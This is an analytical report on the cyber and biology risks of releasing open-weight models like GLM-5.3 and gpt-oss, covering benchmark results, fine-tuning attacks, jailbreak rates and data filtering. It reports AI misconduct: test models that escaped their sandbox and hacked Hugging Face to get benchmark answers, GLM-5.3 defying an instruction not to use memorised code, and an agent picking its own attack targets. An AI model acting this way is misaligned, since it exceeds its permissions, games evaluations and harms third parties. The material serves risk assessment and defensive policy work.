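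For a release decision, the comparison with earlier open models matters more than the comparison with Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored about two and a half times as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which was only two months older. In July, AISI had cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 repeated much of the jump in exploit writing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion weights, about a ninth of Kimi K3's, so a hub could not identify the most dangerous models by size.

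Other testers broadly confirmed Z.ai's account. In its September 17 assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model (quoted in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own comparison, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The percentages are far lower than those on ExploitBench, presumably because only full successes counted. Anthropic has something to gain when an open competitor looks dangerous, but the finding also means that its own restricted model had lost most of its lead within five months.

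The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused nothing and completed three scenarios at least once. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model. Counting a scenario as completed after one success is a sensible way to judge danger but a lenient way to judge reliability, so completing three of the 13 scenarios does not mean that GLM-5.3 would succeed in 23% of attempts.

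GLM-5.3 did worse than GLM-5.2 on one test of finding flaws in code. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, from Semgrep, which sells tools for finding such flaws, reports F1 scores, which combine the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%, compared with 26.8% for GLM-5.2 and 36.9% for Kimi K3. About 82% of GLM-5.3's reports were correct, but it found only 14% of the flaws. Judging the models by this test alone would miss GLM-5.3's gains in exploit writing. The result suggests that those gains did not carry over to every kind of search for flaws.

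### Why one test gives different scores

Even on ExploitBench alone, the published figures for the GLM models vary a great deal.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Rule or set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | – | Share of flags captured |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | – | Joint test with Kimi K3 |
| Z.ai, August | – | 54.4% | Developer's own test |
| CAISI, September | – | about 61% | Best of three attempts per flaw |
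| Japan's institute, first run | 17.5% | 3.8% | One attempt per flaw |
| Japan's institute, corrected run | 21.0% | 52.1% | One attempt per flaw, new settings |

The three results for GLM-5.3 agree quite well, allowing for differences in method. Z.ai's score was 54.4%, or 8.70 points out of 16. CAISI's was about 9.8 points, or 61%, but CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each flaw, which can only raise a score. The Japanese institute mostly allowed one attempt and got 8.34 points, or 52.1%.

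The first Japanese run is the outlier, and the reason for its low score should worry anyone who relies on such scores. On October 2, Japan's AI safety institute (separate from the UK's AISI) had reported that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had come out in August. When it ran GLM-5.3, the average was 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

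The testers checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool for 32 of the 41 flaws. It may have written good exploits, but it got no credit for those it didn't submit. Only 6.4% of the exchanges contained a record of the model's reasoning. The institute then changed three settings at once, so that the model received its earlier reasoning again at each step and ran explicitly in reasoning mode. Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and the score rose almost fourteenfold. GLM-5.3 now reached the top tier on eight flaws, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. Seven of GLM-5.3's eight top-tier results were arbitrary code execution.

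The institute couldn't say how much each setting had contributed. But CAISI had used the settings Z.ai recommends, including preserving the model's reasoning, and its 21.4% for GLM-5.2 is very close to the corrected Japanese figure of 21.0%. CAISI had also first checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores on science and mathematics tests. This check takes little work and might well have caught the problem in the Japanese evaluation at the start.

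Smaller differences remain. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint test and 21.4% in CAISI's own report. Opus 4.8 scored 32.6% with the Japanese institute and 38.1% with CAISI. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so if the Japanese institute had only the public version, blocked requests might explain part of the gap for Opus 4.8. Basing a release decision on a five-point difference between two testers would be unwise.

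A corrected run is inexpensive. The institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost $679, or about $17 per flaw. The work took 74 hours of recorded running time. Any developer with the money to train the model could easily afford several such tests.

### Calculating the lag

The lag is the time between when a closed model first reached a certain level and when an open-weight model did. The dates are easy to find, but people can reasonably disagree about what counts as the same level.

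CAISI combines many tests into one scale, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI sets the scale so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, much as in chess ratings. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 200 points better should succeed about 76% of the time, and one 400 points better about 91%. CAISI plots the abilities against release dates to see which closed model an open one resembles. GLM-5.2 resembled Opus 4.6, which was released in February, so the lag is four months.

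This method doesn't require all models to take the same tests, and it can estimate a missing score, as CAISI did for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on the hacking puzzles. But the formula assumes that hacking is a single ability. GLM-5.3 is level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym and 24 points behind it on ExploitBench, so a single number can't fully reflect both results. The estimate is also less certain when there is little data. Kimi K3's came from ExploitBench alone, so the institutes gave it a wider margin of error.

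The calculation is simpler with a single test. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is 54.4%. Among the closed models that CAISI scored in July, only Mythos Preview did better, with 57.2%. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, as Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, records. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held the weights back for two weeks, to about August 28. The lag is

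April 7 to August 28 = 143 days ≈ 4.7 months

The period up to the announcement was 129 days, or 4.2 months, but that is the wrong end date for judging open weights because nobody except Z.ai's partners could download the model yet.

GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview. Under a stricter rule, the lag would be measured from the newest leading models that GLM-5.3 had fully caught up with, which were Opus 4.6 and the other leading models of February. The lag would then be six to seven months. Closed models improved suddenly in April, so a small disagreement about what counts as a match can add two months to the estimate.

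The choice of test makes an even bigger difference.

| Test of GLM-5.3 | Closed model or level for comparison | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both slightly lower | None |
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, April 2026, slightly higher | 4.7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | Progress that began with GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 8 to 9 months |

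The third row comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. The last row is the least exact, because Irregular said that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it had already seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which doesn't necessarily mean that the two models performed equally well.

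The lag seems to grow as tasks get longer and closer to a real attack, as it did for GLM-5.2 in AISI's study. Someone deciding whether to publish a model should use the test that most resembles the harm they fear. Exploit writing, where the lag is about five months, resembles attacks on people who haven't yet updated their browsers. The longer scenarios resemble attacks that a model carries out alone across a company's network, for which defenders may have a few more months.

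AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, but only defenders with access to the closed model benefit fully. A small software company without access to Mythos Preview might have had no comparable tool until GLM-5.3 appeared, and the same goes for most criminals. A lag of 4.7 months behind a restricted model therefore doesn't mean the public had already had this ability for 4.7 months, and assuming it does would underestimate the marginal risk.

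### Where the scores mislead

Test networks are easier to attack than well-run real ones. The Last Ones has no security staff to stop the intruder and no defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a route to the goal exists. In a real network, a clumsy first attempt might get the attacker locked out, so the ability to retry is less useful than in the laboratory. But an attacker with a cheap model can look for the many organisations that have weak defences.

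ExploitBench isolates V8 in a similar way. A real browser has more layers of protection around V8, so an exploit that works in the test would not necessarily give an attacker control of somebody's computer. The Japanese institute made this point about its own results, and also noted that the automatic grader confirms what an exploit does but not which flaw it used.

GLM-5.3 has since done something closer to a real attack. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that it could build working exploits from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The caveat about V8 is correct, but given this result it offers little reassurance.

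Most of these tests also use known flaws. A model's training data may include descriptions of a flaw, its repair and even a finished exploit. The Japanese institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its answers or remembered them. Irregular studied this problem in a separate test, using flaws its researchers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. It sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported what the model had already found. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memorised code is stored in the model's weights.

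A criminal can still use a memorized exploit against an old, unpatched server. Memory is much less useful against new software, so a high score on old flaws may overstate the danger there. As evidence about new flaws, Z.ai offers a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the vulnerabilities people find to be real when they check, and CyberGym's 759 crashes are a reason to wait for those checks.

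Irregular's first test did not forbid using memorised code. In another test, the researchers explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so anyway and reached the right answers. A tester who looked only at the answers would have credited it with a skill it had not shown. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so this can inflate scores for both downloadable and closed models. Testers can address this by reading the transcripts as well as counting the successes, but that takes much longer.

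Errors of this kind make a model look more capable than it is. A poor set-up has the opposite effect, and AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its set-up for them.

In the first Japanese run, the error was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. The two kinds of error don't cancel out in a decision about a permanent release, because users have unlimited time to find settings the testers missed. A low score should count as reassuring only if the testers can show that the model made a real attempt at the tasks and had the tools to complete them.

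These figures are weak evidence about biology. AISI warned against using its study to draw conclusions about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it scored how readily and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 got 91.4% and Opus 4.8 got 90.9%, so the open model was not behind in textbook knowledge. But to find out whether it could help a novice through a failed experiment, testers would need an uplift study of people doing laboratory work, which takes far longer than running 41 software tasks.

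## Testing what outsiders could turn the model into

Most published scores come from testing a model as its developer released it, but people who download the weights can train it further. To understand what a release would make possible, a developer therefore has to test the most harmful version that someone else could realistically make.

Further training can greatly change how a model responds to dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The researchers point out that developers of earlier open models had assessed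 possible harms by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests, which measures only the unmodified model's behavior.

Outsiders can make a model more dangerous by removing its refusals, so that it uses the knowledge it already has, or by teaching it more about a dangerous subject. They may teach it more without meaning harm. For example, a company that trains a model to find flaws in the company's own software and then publishes the improved copy also gives attackers a better tool.

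### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues took gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI was about to release, and tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far below OpenAI's High level for that risk and that a little extra training wouldn't change this.

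The researchers considered an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. They used the same system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, so their simulated attacker was better equipped than almost anyone outside a leading AI company. They published only an outline of the method and did not release the altered weights.

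With its refusals removed, the model turned down close to 0% of unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general science questions. For biology, the researchers also trained it to search the web and gave it specialised data that a novice probably couldn't have assembled. They compared this model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what people might already get by jailbreaking a closed model.

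| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
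| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why unpublished procedures failed | Worse | Clearly better |

The model did very well on written questions but fell short of human experts at finding errors in procedures, even though the researchers had made training data to address that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

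The cyber training achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder ones written for professionals, as well as on five simulated networks. They blocked websites that contained solutions. The model's score on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. None of the models completed a simulated network without hints. The researchers also tried other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions, but none added more than four percentage points.

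The released gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web search didn't help much either. The model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and a search turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misreading tool output and abandoning promising approaches too early, which had little to do with security.

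OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High level in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

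Wallace and colleagues (2025) wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the ICLR conference version (2026), they instead wrote that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The newer claim is about marginal risk and is easier to check against the evidence.

### How much a failed attack proves

If OpenAI's researchers had brought gpt-oss to the High level, they would have shown that others could do the same. Their failure is weaker evidence that others can't, because it shows only that one team did not succeed with the methods and data it had in 2025. Other people can keep trying for as long as copies of the weights exist.

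The team had plenty of computing power but not much data. Its 264 puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and its tools were fairly simple. The researchers did no extra pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), but acknowledged that doing so might have restored some of the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has since scored 52.1% on ExploitBench in the Japanese institute's corrected run, up from 21.0% for GLM-5.2. eWeek reports that both models use the same base model, so the gain must come mostly from later training. (eWeek gives the size of that base as 700 billion weights, which is hard to reconcile with the 320 billion that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives for GLM-5.3.)

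Suppose a developer had decided never to publish a model that could reach 40% on this test. GLM-5.2 would have been allowed, since it scored 19 points below the limit. But 59 days after its release, Z.ai announced a model built on the same base that scored 12 points above the limit. Few outsiders could have done this with GLM-5.2, because Z.ai had the original training data and a large staff. But another AI company or a government might have, and the developer could not have stopped them.

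This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, in which cybersecurity training barely helped. The most likely explanation is that gpt-oss was too weak at long tasks for such training to make much difference, while GLM-5.2 could already handle them fairly well and mainly needed training on exploits. If so, outside fine-tuning becomes more dangerous as models' general abilities improve, and a developer in 2026 can't use the gpt-oss result as a reason to skip the test.

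The result also depends on the comparison models. OpenAI trained its own model to do harm but did not do the same to the other open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was. That is the right direction to err in when estimating marginal risk. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was therefore roughly level with a model that might have been only one step below the High threshold.

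The ratchet effect applies here too. A developer that followed the same reasoning today could compare its model with GLM-5.3 and release it even if it were far more capable than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and recommended that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

Finally, the tools people use with a model improve after its release. Better software around gpt-oss could prevent many of its failures, such as misjudging how long a command would take. Wallace and colleagues cited earlier work in which programs that divided a job among several AI agents improved results, but they did not build such a program.

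Repeated attempts are also getting cheaper. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. They thought a well-funded attacker might do this when searching open-source code for flaws, but not against a live system, where hundreds of failures would attract attention. DeepSeek's V4-Pro later cost $0.28 per task on some of AISI's short hacking tasks, so 367 attempts would cost about $103. The comparison is very rough because those tasks were easier, but an attacker working offline no longer needs to be well funded.

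Worst-case fine-tuning is still worth doing, because it is the only test discussed here that measures what a developer actually gives away. But the developer should report how much money, data and time the testers had. It should also leave a wide margin below its threshold for progress that the testers could not anticipate, so a model that scores just under the threshold has probably failed.

### How often open models refuse

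Refusals are the most common safeguard built into open-weight models, and several groups have measured how well they work. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that mentioned no malicious purpose.

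SaferAI, a non-profit, got a similar result on its own tasks. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 apparently responds more to stated bad intent than to the task itself. This offers little protection because an attacker can leave the intent out of the request.

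CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones.

In the joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks, CAISI reports.

Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had promised to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing the weights, and to offer the model's most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques in simulated scenarios and got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on.

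A closed model can have classifiers as well as refusal training, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two companies' refusal training. The comparison is still relevant, because a developer that publishes weights is choosing to give up the classifiers.

All of these tests leave the weights unchanged, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether, as OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss confirmed. A high refusal rate can still discourage a casual user who runs the original file and gives up after one attempt. But it should count for very little when a developer estimates what a criminal group could do, because the group can remove the refusals itself or may find a copy on a hub with them already removed.

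### Training models to resist modification

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, but teaching a model to refuse seems to leave the underlying knowledge mostly intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can revive the abilities it hid.

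One proposed remedy, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity rather than only teaching it to refuse. Developers train the model so that this activity becomes scrambled when it encounters a dangerous subject but stays normal otherwise. They can combine this with latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted behaviour while training the model not to show it.

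O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier tests and found that outsiders could consistently undo protections against fine-tuning within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.) They left out another well-known method, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate. Previous testers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

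People can break these protections by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues took a model protected by circuit breaking and trained it on encyclopedia text unrelated to dangerous biology, the protection quickly stopped working. People often fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes, so many of the copies in circulation would lose the safeguard.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most durable safeguard so far is filtering the data before a model is trained. O'Brien and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data to test the effect.

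The filter worked in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list associated with the subject. More than 90% of the documents weren't flagged and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then judged the rest and could return harmless biology documents to the training data. This second stage took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

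The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing should give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gave 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them.

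On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, over about 10,000 steps. According to the researchers, the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with circuit breaking. Training on encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either.

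Testing whether a model can resist 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is cheap. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour for the older H100, that would cost $68, and the newer chip might raise the bill to about $100. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least 10,000 times as much to spend. Retraining a larger model would cost more, but O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to do 100 steps could almost certainly do thousands more.

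They thought the difficulty of getting the data was a stronger barrier. Their attack used an existing collection of 24,453 documents. The collection and its tests had cost over $200,000 to create. Teaching a model truly dangerous material might take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help.

This is a better defence for biology than it might seem, because OpenAI's High level there covers giving novices meaningful help in making known threats, and a novice would struggle to assemble the data. But if even one expert assembles it, retrains the model and posts the result on a hub, every novice can download it.

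The filtered models also had a more immediate weakness, which was that they could still use facts missing from their training if someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models answered well. A search tool might therefore make up for much of what the filter had removed. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could look up the facts without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But a capable model could still save that person a lot of time by finding and combining sources.

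Circuit breaking helped here because it made models bad at using such passages. Combining it with filtering protected against several kinds of attack better than either method alone. But no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant passage, and a serious attacker would presumably do both.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about dangerous biology. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores. They suspected that text resembling real biology had helped the models guess better in multiple-choice tests.

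OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is another reason for caution. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and the two did about equally well on biology. Half the text on a subject may be enough to learn it. Or larger models may be able to work out more of what is missing, in which case the success of *Deep Ignorance* might not carry over to a model the size of Kimi K3. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without training a large model on strictly filtered data.

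Some developers of specialised biological models have taken the same approach. The Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model that learned from DNA sequences instead of text. Genomes are easier to filter than ordinary writing because each one is labelled with the name of its organism. But the protection probably lasts only as long as it is difficult for somebody to supply the missing data and retrain the model, as O'Brien and colleagues found with language models.

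### Why hacking is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as the details of a laboratory method, because only a small fraction of documents contain it and those can be removed. It may work less well for tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people, because they don't depend on particular facts. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to misuse.

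Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either group, but much of it comes from skills that developers want their models to have. To write an exploit, a model has to understand how a program uses memory, find the programmer's mistakes, and test its ideas patiently. Repairing software takes the same skills. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* raises the possibility that cyber risk will grow as models generally get better at reasoning and coding, even when nobody trains them for attacks.

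The gpt-oss experiment supports this view, since the model's main limit was general clumsiness and 264 hacking puzzles did little to help. GLM-5.3 complicates it, because at least some of its skill came from the special practice that Axios reported. A developer can choose not to provide that practice, but outsiders could add it later, and a strong coding model would give them a good start.

A filter could remove descriptions of known flaws and finished exploits. This might make a model noticeably worse at exploiting old flaws, given how often Irregular found memorised code in successful runs, but it would do little to prevent the model from exploiting new ones. GLM-5.3 can hardly have memorised its exploits for the Firefox flaws, which had only just become public. The filter would also remove much of what a model needs to help defenders, who study old exploits to learn what to look for.

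Filtering training data also cannot separate legitimate uses of a technique from criminal ones. Anthropic, explaining what it blocks in its closed model Fable 5, notes that security professionals break into systems and develop exploits as part of their work. They differ from criminals in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The operator of a closed model can at least try to check this, but a training document contains no information about who will eventually use what the model learns from it.

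AISI acknowledges that no current approach guarantees safety for open-weight models, but it thinks several together could reduce the risk meaningfully. It has set out open problems and workable methods in training, safeguarding, auditing and access. Researchers don't yet know whether strictly filtering training data works for very large models, or how much useful knowledge they lose as a result. They also need a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning and supplied information at the same time. Auditors have no agreed budget for a worst-case test, so one developer can spend a million dollars attacking its own model and another a thousand, and both can report that they failed to make their model dangerous.

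Access is different from the other three because it doesn't depend on a safeguard that still works after someone else has the model. A developer could, for example, publish the weights of a model trained without dangerous biology and keep the missing material in a separate database for approved researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this arrangement for closed models, where the provider controls both parts. With open weights, the developer would control only the database, but a filtered model that reads well would still be useful to people allowed to consult the database. Hacking has no obvious equivalent, because the dangerous part is a skill and not a collection of facts.

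## Weighing misuse against use by defenders

Developers can't easily leave hacking skill out of a good coding model, so publishing one helps both people who repair software and people who break into it. Whether to publish depends largely on which group gains more. Both sides of the debate over publishing these models cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The breach of Hugging Face

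OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, on the exploit-writing tasks of ExploitGym. To measure their full abilities, it had reduced their refusals and left out the usual classifiers. The models had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they got out through a previously unknown software flaw, guessed that Hugging Face might store the test's answers, and broke into its production systems to get them. Nobody had told them to do this. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours and would have taken a skilled human weeks.

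Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew who was responsible for the intrusion. According to the disclosure, an AI system that sorts security alerts first flagged the intrusion. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Its staff fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

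The staff also had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent it to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

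Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, took the incident as proof that safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A letter to readers of an AI newsletter, *when guardrails go wrong*, made a similar point more sharply: closed models had carried out the attack, other closed models had refused to help the defenders, and an open model had helped them.

That summary is fair, and the refusals are a drawback of safeguards. Hugging Face was also an obvious candidate for vetted access, but OpenAI brought it into its trusted-access programme only after the breach. If Hugging Face had arranged such access beforehand, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 to get past the refusals. It would still have had to send the log to another company, which a hospital with patient data might not be able to do.

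The incident is weaker evidence for publishing models that are good at attacking. GLM-5.2 read and sorted attack commands well, even though it had failed to complete a single exploit in the government institutes' tests. A developer can reasonably cite the incident in favour of releasing a model like GLM-5.2. It offers less support for releasing GLM-5.3, whose main advance was in writing exploits, which nobody at Hugging Face needed.

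Blaming the attack on closed models is also a bit misleading, because OpenAI had weakened or removed their safeguards for the test, which anyone can do to a downloaded model. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that, up to then, restricted access had probably made the strongest models good for security overall. If the same abilities became widely available, Epoch AI would expect many more attacks at least as sophisticated as this one. Based on its own experience, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

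### Two arguments and their premises

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", as The Next Web reports. With AISI's point about permanence added, the argument against release is roughly this:

1. A published model that writes exploits gives many attackers an ability they lacked.
2. Attackers adopt new tools faster than hospitals and small companies can repair their systems.
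3. Nobody can withdraw the model if the damage turns out to be large.

Therefore developers shouldn't publish such a model.

Papadatos supports the second premise with the example that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital can't. This seems right about installing updates, but updates are only part of defence. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a recovered log in which an AI agent, after a single human prompt, surveyed widely used products and picked its own targets. Ordinary, careful configuration stopped it. A hospital that sets up its systems properly once can get some protection even if it is slow to install updates.

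The third premise is true, and it is a reason to demand stronger evidence before releasing a model than before launching a service the company can switch off. It doesn't show that the damage will be large.

Delangue, on the other side, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, which Papadatos calls overstated. Combined with the argument in Jensen Huang's open letter, this gives a case for release with these premises:

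1. Far more people defend computers than attack them.
2. Lists of vetted users leave most of those defenders out.
3. Attackers will get comparable tools anyway.

Therefore publishing a model helps defence more than attack.

Defenders surely outnumber criminals, but this matters less than it seems to. If a thousand defenders find the same flaw in Linux, the result is still one repair, while a single criminal who writes an exploit for it puts every machine without that repair at risk. Security depends on how many different flaws people repair and how quickly the repairs reach users, so more defenders help only to the extent that they improve one of these.

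The same fact weakens the complaint about vetted lists. People who are not on a list still benefit when someone on it finds a flaw in software they use. Fasano and colleagues report that vetted defenders given early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But none of those defenders was going to read Hugging Face's logs or check the code that a small company wrote for its own use, so the case for broad access is strongest for systems that only their owners can examine.

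In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe wants defenders to have AI agents working throughout their networks before attackers automate their own work. Saxe considered it likely that attackers would do so in 2026. Cheap open-weight models would make these agents affordable. Semgrep found that GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 at finding flaws in code, at a fraction of the cost. But the hospital in Papadatos's example is among the organisations least likely to have staff who can set up such agents.

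As for the third premise, attackers do eventually get comparable tools, but defenders can act during the lag of several months. How much they achieve depends on how fast people fix the flaws the models find.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

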